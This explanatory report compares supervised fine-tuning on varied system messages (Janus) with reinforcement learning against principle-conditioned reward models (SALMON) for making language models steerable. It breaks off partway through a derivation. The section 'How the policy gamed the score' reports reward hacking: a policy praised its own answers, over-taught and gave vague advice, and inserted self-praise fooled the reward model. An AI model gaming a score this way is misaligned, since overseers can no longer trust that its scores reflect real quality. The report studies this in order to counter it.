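# Fine-tuning on varied system messages compared with reinforcement learning on principle-conditioned rewards for making language models steerable

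## What is being compared, and what steerability means

A large language model is steerable to the extent that its output follows wishes stated when it is used. Developers usually state these wishes in a system message (or system prompt), which is text placed before the user's request that tells the model how to behave throughout the conversation. Models follow some system messages well and others badly, and researchers have proposed two kinds of training to make them follow system messages better. One is to show the model thousands of different system messages, each with a good answer to imitate. The other is to have the model write its own answers and reward those that score well against a principle written in plain language.

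### One request, two answers

In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) trained the Janus models on varied system messages. In one of their examples, a user wants a Python function that takes two strings and returns a boolean to show which is longer. The system message describes a Python mentor who goes straight to code and offers several ways to solve a problem, for an audience that knows basic programming. The matching answer starts with a function whose body is the single line `return len(str1) > len(str2)`, then gives a second function that returns a sentence.

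A different system message, invented here for illustration, might read: "Your reader has never programmed. Explain the idea before you show any code." The mentor's answer is still correct Python, but it suits this reader poorly. A good answer would explain what a string and its length are, say why comparing two lengths gives True or False, and only then show one short function. Lee and colleagues make the same point on their conference poster, which shows two responses to this coding request; the preferred one depends on whether the reader wants concepts or code.

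A stated value is a plain-language description of a quality the answer should have, such as "Explain the idea before the code." It becomes a principle when someone uses it as a criterion for judging answers. Stated values are looser than the guardrails that much research on system messages examines. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counts an instruction as a guardrail only if compliance can be judged as an objective pass or fail, so "Respond only in English" qualifies but "respond humorously" does not. Many stated values are like the second example, so somebody has to judge whether the answer complied, and how far.

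Following a value also means not changing anything the user didn't ask to change. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, describe a steerable model as one that reliably satisfies a wide set of specific user goals, and they call changes that nobody requested "side effects". In their example, a user wants the sentence "Cats are animals" to be harder to read and a little longer, and the model's version begins "Say, felines are totally like...". The vocabulary is harder, but the chatty tone is a side effect. They measure the mismatch as the distance between the text the user wanted and the text the model produced.

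### The training methods

The policy is the language model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, and training shifts those probabilities.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trainers collect prompts with example answers, known as demonstrations, and train the model to make those answers more probable. Training minimises the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the collection, a term that is large when the policy $\pi$ gives the example answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a low probability. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as imitation of an expert. It depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and errors can compound once the policy's own text differs from the text it was trained on.

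Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The policy generates its own, a scorer gives each one a number, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common version in which the policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the spread. If every answer in the group scores the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt, so it must sometimes produce a better answer for training to reinforce.

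The number may come from a simple program, for instance one that counts words. For a quality such as clarity it usually comes from a reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it produces a single score $r(x, y)$. Trainers fit it to pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big),$$

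where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the better answer outscores the worse one by a wide margin.

A reward model is an imperfect judge, and a policy can learn to raise its score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. This is reward hacking. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, found that their assistant often praised its own work, which disrupted the reward model's judgement. A standard precaution is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$. The policy then maximises

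$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved and $\beta$ sets the price of moving them.

Preference optimisation, usually DPO or ORPO, trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It samples no new answers during training and needs no separate reward model. Lee and colleagues' pairs suit steering because the preferred answer was written for the system message in the prompt, while the rejected answer was written for a different system message on the same request. Under the beginner's message above, the code-first answer would be the rejected one, even though its only fault is that it doesn't fit that message.

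Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one that scores highest, without changing the policy. Lee and colleagues drew 64 answers and used a reward model to choose one, while Chang and colleagues kept the answer closest to the user's goal. Every request takes more compute, since the model has to generate N answers to deliver one.

In practice these methods overlap. Jiang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind ChatGPT, starts with SFT and then adds reinforcement learning. A comparison labeled "SFT versus RL" is therefore often a comparison of SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

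### Three places where a stated value can enter

SFT can include a stated value in a demonstration's prompt, as a system message $s$ placed before the request $x$. The loss on the demonstrated answer $y$ is then $-\log \pi(y \mid s, x)$. This works because the same request recurs with different system messages and different answers. The Janus data pair each of 65,653 requests with three system messages, so a policy that ignores $s$ cannot fit all three answers well.

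A written principle $p$ can also go into the reward model's input, so that the score becomes $r(x, y, p)$. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model receives only the request and the answer, and its weights encode one fixed standard. Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, builds its reward model by using written principles to decide which answer in each training pair is better, but the reward model never receives those principles as input. SALMON's reward model does, so trainers can change the standard by editing a sentence. *RewardAnything* (2025) similarly argues that reward models should follow plain-language principles much as chat models follow instructions, without new preference data and retraining for each task.

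The remaining place where a principle can appear is the policy's input during reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues define the policy's objective using only the user's request, and their reward model scores each answer by principles that the policy does not receive. This training makes the principles part of the model's default behavior. The developer can therefore shape the model, but a user who later wants it to follow a different principle has to rely on the instruction-following ability it had before this training. To make the model steerable at the time of use, the natural design is to give the policy the same principle that the reward model uses to score its answer.

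In Chang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiment, the prompt asks for a change such as "slightly more formal", and the reward is higher the closer the rewritten text comes to that goal. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) put a constraint in the system message, for example that the whole response must be in lowercase, and a small program checks the answer. Both scorers are formulas or programs, so they avoid the errors of a learned judge but cover only qualities that can be computed.

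| Method | Value in the demonstration's prompt | Value in the scorer's input | Value in the policy's input during RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | No | No | No |
| Constitutional AI | No | No (it decides the scorer's training pairs) | No |
| Janus, SFT only | Yes | No scorer | No RL |
| Janus with best-of-64 | Yes | Yes | No RL |
| SALMON | No | Yes | No |
| Chang and colleagues | No demonstrations | Yes, as a target in a formula | Yes |
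| Zheng and colleagues | No demonstrations | Yes, as a check in a program | Yes |

### Why a model may ignore a new system message

Mu and colleagues stress that models learn to give the system message precedence through supervised or reinforcement learning. Nothing in a model's code makes it obey that message. They also found that a model that follows a constraint in the user's message does not always follow the same constraint in the system message, and that specific training can help.

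Lee and colleagues suspected that open models were weak at following varied system messages because developers had trained them with one generic message, typically "You are a helpful assistant". The fine-tuning experiments in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) still kept the default system prompt throughout training and evaluation. It is hard to know how common this is among commercial models, since developers rarely disclose the types and diversity of system prompts they train on, according to *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark of how models rank competing instructions.

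Lin and colleagues offer the clearest evidence for a mechanism. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets by moving up, down, left or right. The training prompts always used those four command words, and the model solved 98% of ordinary puzzles. When the researchers changed the prompt so that, for example, 1 meant up and 2 meant down, it solved none.

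To test whether the model had forgotten how to play, Lin and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for numbers but kept scoring that accepted only the old words. The model scored 93%, so it was still playing well but answering in the old vocabulary despite the new instructions. They conclude that a part of the prompt that never varies in training carries no information, so the model learns to ignore it.

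To remedy this, they drew four random words as command names for each training example and stated the mapping in the prompt. Success on the unseen command names rose to between 84% and 92%, but success on ordinary puzzles fell from 98% to 91%. Puzzles have right answers, and a command name is far simpler than a stated value. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to open-ended writing. Still, the experiment shows that a frozen prompt can by itself produce the failure that Lee and colleagues had suspected.

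Training with a fixed system prompt is probably not the only reason models are hard to steer. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) treats the trained habit of being a helpful assistant as working against some system messages, such as those that ask the model to decline off-topic questions or simulate low ability. Varying the wording of system messages alone would not remove this conflict if every example answer still showed the same eagerness to help.

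Extra reasoning at the time of use doesn't reliably make up for the training either. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), a benchmark of system-message following with images, tested four commercial models with their "thinking" mode on and off. Thinking tended to help the GPT-5.4 models and often hurt the Claude models. The paper concludes that the effect depends on how a model was trained and not just on its size.

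### Why not train a model for each user

The alternative to a steerable model is a separate model for each set of preferences. Lee and colleagues object that each set would require collecting new preference data and training a new reward model and a new language model. The number of possible sets is also very large, because their dataset contains 797,904 distinct value descriptions and a single system message combines several of them.

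Part of this objection has weakened. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) covers methods that keep the main model fixed and learn only a small set of parameters for each user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that these parameters can be stored and switched efficiently across millions of users. It adds that prompts are also limited, because a long user history has to be compressed to fit and a prompt steers surface behaviour more easily than underlying reasoning.

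So storage is no longer a decisive reason against training per user, but data and time still are. An add-on has to learn from examples of what its user likes, and it cannot reflect a preference the user typed ten seconds ago. Training per user may well be the better tool for stable tastes that people find hard to put into words, but one model has to serve everybody when users can state their values and may change them tomorrow.

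### The question

This report compares how well the two training methods make a model follow values it has not seen, given the same base model and equal resources. Resources include data, computing time, and any stronger model that wrote the demonstrations or judged the answers. An unseen value is one that did not occur in training, though how different it must be from the training values is disputed. For example, a model trained on "assume no background knowledge" has arguably already seen "write for a complete beginner".

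Nobody appears to have run that experiment. Comparing Janus with SALMON is not equivalent, because Janus started from a model with 7 billion parameters and learned from GPT-4 Turbo's answers, while SALMON started from a model with 70 billion parameters and used no stronger teacher. Zheng and colleagues did train one model both ways, but on constraints that a program can check. The evidence therefore consists of imperfect comparisons, which people can reasonably interpret differently.

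One position is that demonstrations suffice, because enough variety in the system messages teaches a policy to use whichever message it receives. Another is that the policy needs a reward conditioned on the principle, because its own answers are never scored during imitation, so the specific ways they miss the stated value are never corrected. The third is to use both, with demonstrations to get the policy close to a good answer and a preference signal to improve it further.

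## The case for fine-tuning on varied system messages

Language models once needed separate training for each task, such as translating or summarising. Instruction tuning removed most of that need by training one model on many tasks, each with a written instruction, so that it could handle new tasks from a description alone. Lee and colleagues apply the same reasoning to values. A model trained on enough different system messages, each with an answer that fits, should learn the general skill of adapting to a system message, even one describing a value that was not in its training data.

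They call the system message a "meta-instruction" because it tells the model how to carry out whatever instruction comes next. The Python mentor's message, for example, would suit almost any coding request, so a user or an application can reuse it.

Another argument for varied system messages is that they make the reason for a preference explicit. Ordinary preference data shows which answer someone chose, but not why. If one annotator prefers code and another prefers conceptual explanations, their choices contradict each other, and a model trained on both learns some compromise. When the system message specifies what the reader wants, the two choices no longer conflict because they belong to different prompts.

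When Lin and colleagues added worked reasoning to the demonstrations in their varied puzzle prompts, SFT handled both harder puzzles and new command names, and it matched or beat their reinforcement-learning baselines. On this view, better data can correct SFT's reputed tendency to memorise.

### Building the Multifaceted Collection

Lee and colleagues built their training set, the Multifaceted Collection, by drawing 100,000 instructions from five public preference datasets and removing those that already seemed to state a preference. They found these by searching for phrases such as "you are" and "imagine". An instruction such as "think like you are answering to a five year old" would have pulled every generated value toward that one reader. This filtering left 65,653 instructions. About 70% of them come from a single source, OpenHermesPreferences, and one set of coding questions supplies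 more than a fifth of the total, so the collection leans toward technical help.

Next they wrote a hierarchy of values by hand, with 4 dimensions, 18 subdimensions and 107 seed values. The seeds for tone draw partly on research into personality, so they include "anxiety" and "self-pitying" as well as "polite" and "funny". The table shows the hierarchy and the collection's values for the request about comparing two strings.

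| Dimension | Hand-written subdimensions | Value for the string-comparison request |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Formality, clarity, conciseness, vividness, format, tone | Format: code-centric |
| Background knowledge | Basic, novice, intermediate, advanced, expert | Intermediate: understands basic programming concepts |
| Informativeness | Depth, creativity, efficiency, practicality | Creativity: provides variations |
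| Harmlessness | Accuracy, morality, trustworthiness | Morality: ensures code ethics |

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, did the rest of the writing, in three steps.

1. It received an instruction and a randomly chosen set of seed values as an example, and wrote a new set to suit the instruction. Each set has one value per dimension, with a description of at most two sentences. Lee and colleagues ran this step three times per instruction. GPT-4 Turbo was free to invent subdimensions as well, and their number grew from 18 to 6,027.
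2. It turned each set of values into a system message of about one paragraph, after seeing three of the 50 examples that Lee and colleagues had written by hand. The rules required a role for the model to play, and they ruled out bullet points and any content missing from the value descriptions. For the string request, this step produced the Python mentor.
3. It received the system message together with the instruction and wrote the answer that the student model would learn to imitate.

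The mentor's answer reflects most of its four values. Its second function returns a sentence although the user asked for a boolean, so the request for variations slightly overrode the user's request. The value about ethics barely applies to a function that compares two lengths. This is a drawback of requiring one value from every dimension for every request.

With three value sets for every instruction, the collection comes to about 197,000 examples.

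The hierarchy's practical purpose is to avoid unsuitable preferences. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo invent preferences freely for ten instructions, some were irrelevant, such as a preference for nutritional information in a mathematics problem that involved apples. Others gave away part of the solution. Ten cases is a small sample, but the second fault would be serious in training data, because the student could score well by copying the hint.

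The quality checks are mostly automatic because the collection is too large for anyone to read in full. A small Llama model from Meta rated 20,000 of the system messages from 1 to 5, with averages of 3.74 for relevance and specificity and 4.01 for coherence and naturalness. Nearly a third scored below 4 on relevance. The three value sets for an instruction do differ, as the word sequences in their descriptions have an average overlap of only about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

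### What the loss can teach

Janus's training uses the ordinary SFT loss, with the system message $s$ placed before the instruction $x$. GPT-4 Turbo's answer $y$ consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and training on the collection $D$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses a loss of the same form to push models toward an emotion or a personality. In standard practice, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the sum covers only the answer. The prompt supplies context, but the model gets no training in writing prompts.

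The formula also shows what the best possible student would be. Let $\pi_T(y \mid s, x)$ be the probability that the teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, gives answer $y$. With unlimited data, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,x}\Big[\,H\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s,x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s,x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s,x)\big)\Big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures how much the teacher's answers vary, and training the student cannot change it. The KL term between teacher and student reaches zero only when the two match, so the student learns the teacher's mapping from stated value to answer. The loss does not directly compare the answer with the stated value. If GPT-4 Turbo writes four paragraphs when the system message asks for concise answers, the student is trained to do the same.

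The formula also doesn't guarantee anything about system messages outside the training distribution, so the case for fine-tuning depends partly on a bet that the model will generalise to them. With 197,000 different messages to fit, learning to respond to what a message means should be easier than memorising each one, and a model that has learned to do this should also respond to the meaning of new messages.

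The prompt format limits what this training covers. Lee and colleagues used Mistral's template, which has no separate slot for a system message, so they put the system message before the instruction in the user's turn. Janus therefore learned to adapt to a description at the top of the prompt. Lee and colleagues did not set out to include users who contradict the system message, so the collection teaches a model little about whether to follow the user or the system message when they conflict.

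### How Janus performed in 2024

Lee and colleagues trained the pretrained Mistral 7B v0.2 on all the examples and called the result Janus 7B. To test it, they took 315 instructions from five existing benchmarks and had GPT-4 Turbo write three new system messages for each, along with reference answers and scoring rubrics. Human annotators checked the 945 items, and 921 remained after the worst were removed.

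One test instruction is to decide whether sunlight filling a room caused someone to open the curtains or the reverse. One system message paired with it calls for a mentor who reasons in clear logical steps, and another calls for a physics tutor whose audience has a moderate grasp of the subject. Given the second message, Janus and GPT-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4, both adapted to the tutor's role and brought up photons. Janus went into far more detail, including how different fabrics absorb or reflect light, while GPT-4-0613 kept the physics to one short paragraph.

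Human judges then compared Janus with three other models on 315 of the 921 items, one chosen at random for each instruction. The judges saw the rubric and the reference answer, and could pick a winner or call both answers good or both poor. Janus won, or tied with both answers good, in 75.2% of comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4-0613.

These percentages come from the results section and agree with the paper's abstract. The introduction instead gives 74.8%, 70.8% and 57.9%, calls them win rates, and lists the last opponent as GPT-4 Turbo. The discrepancy in the last figure matters most, because 57.9% would be a much narrower lead than 66.4%. Either way, a rate that includes ties overstates how often people preferred Janus.

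GPT-4 Turbo also scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four rubrics, one for each dimension. The table shows average scores over the 921 items.

| Model | Average judge score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 (the starting point for Janus) | 2.23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.91 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 4.10 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4.10 |
| Janus 7B | 4.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (the teacher) | 4.35 |
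| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4.39 |

Much of the rise from 2.23 to 4.17 comes from a pretrained model learning to answer requests at all. Mistral 7B Instruct is a fairer comparison because Mistral's own developers tuned it to follow instructions, and Janus beats it by 0.24. Janus leads Llama 3 8B Instruct by only 0.07. Most of that lead comes from one of the test's five parts, where Janus scored 4.06 against 3.88, and Janus lost on another part by 4.01 to 4.17. The paper's introduction gives Janus an average of 4.24, but the results table lists that score for a version with further preference training.

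Llama 3 70B Instruct came first without any training on the collection. A larger model with good general training can evidently follow unfamiliar system messages well, so the case for Janus is mainly that this data helps a small model.

Training on varied system messages did not make Janus less helpful in general. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, its win rate after correcting for length was 26.9%, compared with 22.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 17.1% for Mistral 7B Instruct. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 prompts from real users, Janus scored 20.9, Llama 17.9 and Mistral 10.8. On MT-Bench, which includes follow-up questions, Janus led Llama by only 7.7 to 7.6. Some of this improvement probably comes from imitating a strong teacher, regardless of what the system messages contained.

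To measure toxicity, Lee and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts. Janus wrote at least one toxic continuation for 6% of prompts, compared with 11% for Mistral 7B Instruct and 12% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Janus's lower rate may result from the harmlessness value in every system message it was trained on. The test does not show how Janus would respond to a system message that asks for something harmful, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the model's flexibility may make it easier to misuse.

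### What later work did with the data and the idea

These results all date from 2024 and come from a small model, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote every system message in the training data and the test. Real system messages can look different from GPT-4 Turbo's one-paragraph personas. Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 real ones for training from OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat, where users publish their own assistants. They counted an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt across their experiments. One prompt describes Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's Inner Harbor who may reply only with quacks and actions and has a secret that users can unlock with an exact phrase.

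For each system prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five user messages that fit it and five that conflict with it, such as one ordering Carlos to speak English. The Multifaceted Collection lacks such conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote the answers. Mu and colleagues combined these examples with 20,000 from the Multifaceted Collection and with several other datasets, for a total of about 151,000. As a baseline, they trained the same models on an equal number of examples with generic system prompts.

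The comparison covered four pretrained models and five tests of system-prompt following, and the richer mixture scored higher in all twenty cases. For Llama 3 8B the gains ranged from 3.4 to 10 percentage points. This is good evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters when the base model and the amount of data stay the same. It is weaker evidence that varied system messages in particular caused the gains, because the richer mixture also added tool use, refusals and real conversations.

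For models that have already been through instruction tuning, fine-tuning on varied system messages can improve some skills while damaging another. With the richer mixture, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 54.9% to 78.7% on a test of rule-following and from 55.5% to 77.1% on a test of resistance to hijacking. But it fell from 61.9% to 29.2% on a test that fills the conversation with examples of unrelated tasks to distract the model from its system prompt. Two other instruction-tuned Llama models also got worse on that test. One likely reason is that seven of the eight datasets in the mixture contain only single exchanges, while many of the distractor conversations run over several turns.

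Real system prompts are also scarce. *Who Controls the Conversation* (2026) assembled 1,309 of them from nine sources and notes that many AI companies keep theirs confidential. *SysBench* (2024), a test of whether models follow system messages, uses 500 that annotators selected from online logs and edited. A developer who wants prompts as varied as those in the Multifaceted Collection therefore still has to generate most of them.

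*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) uses the Multifaceted Collection without fine-tuning the language model. It trains a small add-on on about 65,000 preference pairs from the collection. As the model generates text, the add-on scores each candidate next token by how well it fits the system message. The method also uses a second signal that needs no training, obtained by comparing the model's next-token predictions under the real system message with those under a neutral one and amplifying the difference.

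On the Janus test, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, combining the trained add-on with the untrained signal raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 3.25 to 3.95. The add-on alone reached 3.43, and the untrained signal alone reached 3.68. So even a very small model already responds to unfamiliar system messages more than its ordinary output suggests. Fine-tuning may therefore have less to teach than the size of the collection implies, since it partly strengthens a response the model already has.

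Kim and colleagues argue that methods that train models to follow system prompts adapt poorly to unseen prompts. Their main experiments do not test this claim, because they include no model fine-tuned on the same data.

One result suggests that current models can make good use of Janus-style system messages without Janus's training. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) derived written principles from 20 preference pairs and, without changing the model's weights, put them into a prompt as either a Janus-style persona paragraph or a numbered list. They compared the answers with those of a model trained by DPO. When they picked the 20 pairs at random, the paragraph won 69.8% of comparisons on average and the list won 46.6%. The paragraph did better than the list under four of the five ways of picking pairs.

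*Steerable by Design* (2026) applies the idea during pretraining. Its models learn from the start to write under an extra steering input, and about 361,000 of their 1.25 million fine-tuning conversations also include steering. However, this input consists of features extracted from a model's internal activity, so a user could not type it as a system message.

### Does the teacher set a ceiling?

The most direct objection to imitation is that its loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, so the student should never follow stated values better than the teacher does. GPT-4 Turbo, the teacher, scored 4.35 and Janus, the student, scored 4.17, which fits this prediction.

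Fine-tuning can also pass on the teacher model's mistakes. Annotators rated 70% of the reference answers in the Janus test good. Another 23.7% answered the request but did not comply with the system message, and 6.3% were poor. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training answers in much the same way. If they have similar faults, nearly a quarter of the demonstrations train the model to answer the request and neglect the stated value, and generating more examples by the same method would not help.

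In practice, a student can exceed the ceiling given by the formula, because it also uses what it learned in pretraining. When Lee and colleagues repeated their training with Llama 3 8B as the base model, the resulting model outscored GPT-4 Turbo on two of the test's five parts. A student may also copy a teacher's usual behavior more readily than its occasional mistakes, though nobody has tested whether that explains these scores.

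A better reply is that the teacher is really the whole process that produces the demonstrations, which trainers can improve. They can filter the answers or use a stronger model than one from early 2024, though they may not need a stronger one. In *System Message Generation for User Preferences using Open-Source Models*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2025) had open models write their own system messages and matching answers, then trained the models on the results. On the Janus test, Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 4.41 to 4.54 and Llama 3.1 8B from 4.12 to 4.21. By this measure, a model can surpass its teacher by training on its own demonstrations.

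The gains are small, though. The paper reports a gain of 0.9 points for Llama, but its table supports only 0.09. This training probably makes a model do more consistently what it could already do with a good prompt, and it is unclear how far that can go. The approach still has a practical appeal for companies because, as Jeong and colleagues point out, licences often restrict the commercial use of public datasets.

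The results from Mu and colleagues are harder for supporters of imitation to answer. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct stayed below GPT-4o, its teacher for the real-prompt examples, on all five tests. After a further stage of DPO, it passed GPT-4o on three of them, though one of those margins was too small to mean much. For the real prompts, DPO still used GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones, but it added answers from a much weaker Mistral model as examples of what to avoid. Mu and colleagues suggest that the bad examples may have helped so much because guardrails generally have clear right and wrong answers, which is often not true of a value such as clarity or warmth.

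## The case for training against a reward that reads the principle

The first argument for this training is that it corrects the policy's own mistakes. If the policy tends to open with a code block even when a system message asks for the idea before the code, reinforcement learning penalizes that habit, unlike imitation.

Supporters also argue that judging is easier than writing. A reader can tell within a minute whether an explanation of string lengths would confuse a beginner, but writing a good one takes longer. This difference matters most where no teacher model is good enough to imitate. Sun and colleagues object that the usual combination of SFT and RLHF assumes people can always demonstrate or evaluate what a model does. In SALMON, people write a few general principles, and a model judges responses against them.

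The last argument is that a reward model can be reused if it takes the principle as input, since it can score the same answer for brevity and then for detail. *RewardAnything* gives the example of a customer service chatbot that may need short answers and a research assistant that may need long ones.

### How SALMON teaches a reward model to read

SALMON began with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta. Sun and colleagues gave it basic assistant behaviour through SFT on answers it had written itself, guided by 17 rules and six worked examples. They then used the resulting model to build the reward model's training data.

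1. The model wrote two answers, A and B, to each of about 9,800 prompts.
2. The same model judged each pair under ten principles, one at a time. Sun and colleagues compared the log-probabilities it gave to the replies "(A)" and "(B)", and took the difference as the preference score. They repeated the question with the answers swapped and averaged the results, because models often favour one position.
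3. For each training example they drew a random handful of the principles and replaced some with their opposites. The opposite of "Concise", for instance, tells the response to avoid addressing the task directly.
4. They labelled one answer as the better of the two by looking only at the principle with the largest score difference.

Their own worked example has three principles, with "Ethical" negated.

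| Principle | Score for A | Score for B | A's lead | A's lead after negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ethical (negated) | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

"Ethical" has the largest gap, and the list contains its opposite, so A is labeled the winner. If the list had contained the ordinary version of "Ethical", B would have won. The same two answers can therefore get opposite labels under different lists, and a reward model that ignored the list could not fit all the labels. Janus's data work the same way.

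The labelling rule is crude, though. It trains the reward model to follow whichever principle separates the answers most, so an answer that is slightly better on two principles and clearly worse on a third loses. The rule also doesn't let developers give one principle more weight than another.

Sun and colleagues list Dromedary-2, the assistant they trained this way, as needing six human demonstrations and no preference annotations, but they count only new annotations. Before training the reward model with any principles, they pretrained it on 160,000 human preferences that Anthropic had published and another 160,000 preferences from a Stanford dataset.

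Much of the reward model's accuracy probably came from those borrowed labels. When the SFT model picked the more harmless of two answers, it agreed with Anthropic's human labels only 54.3% of the time, while the pretrained reward model reached 70.3% before any training on principles. Judging may be easier than writing, but the 2023 SFT model still did it poorly.

### Reinforcement learning and its results

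For reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues wrote a list of 14 principles that partly overlaps with the first ten. For each prompt, they drew three at random and added them to the reward model's input. They drew "Consistent Reasoning" more often for reasoning questions and "Ethical" more often for prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They then trained the policy against the resulting scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

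Sun and colleagues also added two terms to the score that were unrelated to the principles, because their judge was sometimes unreliable at picking the more helpful answer. One was a bonus for replying in the user's language, and the other was a bonus for length, which became a penalty on reasoning questions.

On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, Dromedary-2 scored 7.37 and Llama 2 Chat 70B scored 6.88. This was notable in 2023 because Meta had collected more than a million preference annotations for its model. However, Dromedary-2 already scored 6.91 before reinforcement learning, so SFT alone had roughly matched Llama 2 Chat, and the SALMON stage added 0.46. Some of that gain may come from the length bonus, since Sun and colleagues note that people and well-trained assistants tend to prefer longer responses. On AlpacaEval, Dromedary-2 scored lower than Llama 2 Chat, at 88.3% compared with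 92.7%.

Reinforcement learning improved truthfulness more clearly. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 89% to 98%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 75% to 84%, so the model did not simply become evasive.

In one before-and-after sample of steering, a user asks the model to speak like Elon Musk and explain why people should go to Mars. Before reinforcement learning, the model replies that an AI language model can't fully emulate a real person, and gives a generic list. Afterwards, it answers in the first person as Musk. Sun and colleagues say they cherry-picked their samples, so this example is not a measurement, but the earlier reply shows the kind of habit that more imitation of an assistant would tend to preserve.

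### How the policy gamed the score

In early runs, Sun and colleagues saw the policy raise its score in ways they did not want. It gave high-level advice where the user needed a concrete solution, praised its own answer at the end, and over-taught, for example by solving a math problem and then adding a similar one that nobody had asked about.

The usual remedy is to collect fresh human preferences on the policy's latest answers and update the reward model, as Anthropic and Meta each did about weekly for their assistants. Sun and colleagues instead wrote one extra principle against each habit and added it to the reward model's input. For example, they discouraged self-praise by telling the reward model that the AI should avoid commenting on its own response. Training on negated principles had prepared the reward model for such prohibitions.

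They tested the self-praise fix on pairs of answers that people had already compared. To fool the scorer, they inserted a passage that began "This response perfectly engages with the instruction" and then called the response helpful, accurate and safe.

| Reward model | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy with self-praise inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on human preferences, no principles | 71.8% | 56.3% |
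| With helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| With the added principle against self-praise | 69.8% | 89.8% |

The middle row shows a risk of this whole approach. Training the reward model to read principles made it much easier to fool than the version without them, and its 17.3% is far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because a scorer trained to look for helpfulness and accuracy also rewards text that claims to be helpful and accurate.

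The recovery to 89.8% overstates how much better the reward model became at judging quality. It is 20 points above the same model's accuracy on ordinary pairs, which makes sense only if the model now uses the self-praise to identify the worse answer. The added principle countered one known trick with a single sentence and no retraining, but it didn't improve the model's judgment of quality. Sun and colleagues call the three added principles markedly effective, but the figures they give are for the reward model, not for policies trained with and without the principles.

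This kind of patch has since become more systematic. Many developers now score the answers to a request with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *CARE* (2026) traces reward hacking under rubrics to loopholes in the criteria and to newly found tricks that the rubric doesn't cover. It proposes repairing rubrics during training by rewriting the flawed criterion or adding a constraint. SALMON's extra principles were constraints of this sort, which the researchers wrote by hand after reading the policy's answers. In both approaches, a person or a program has to notice the trick before the reward can be repaired.

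### What changes when the policy sees the principle

The mathematics of the drift penalty shows why it matters whether the policy also reads the principle during training.

As before, the policy $\pi$ maximises its expected score minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. For one prompt $x$, define a new distribution by reweighting the starting model,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

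where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

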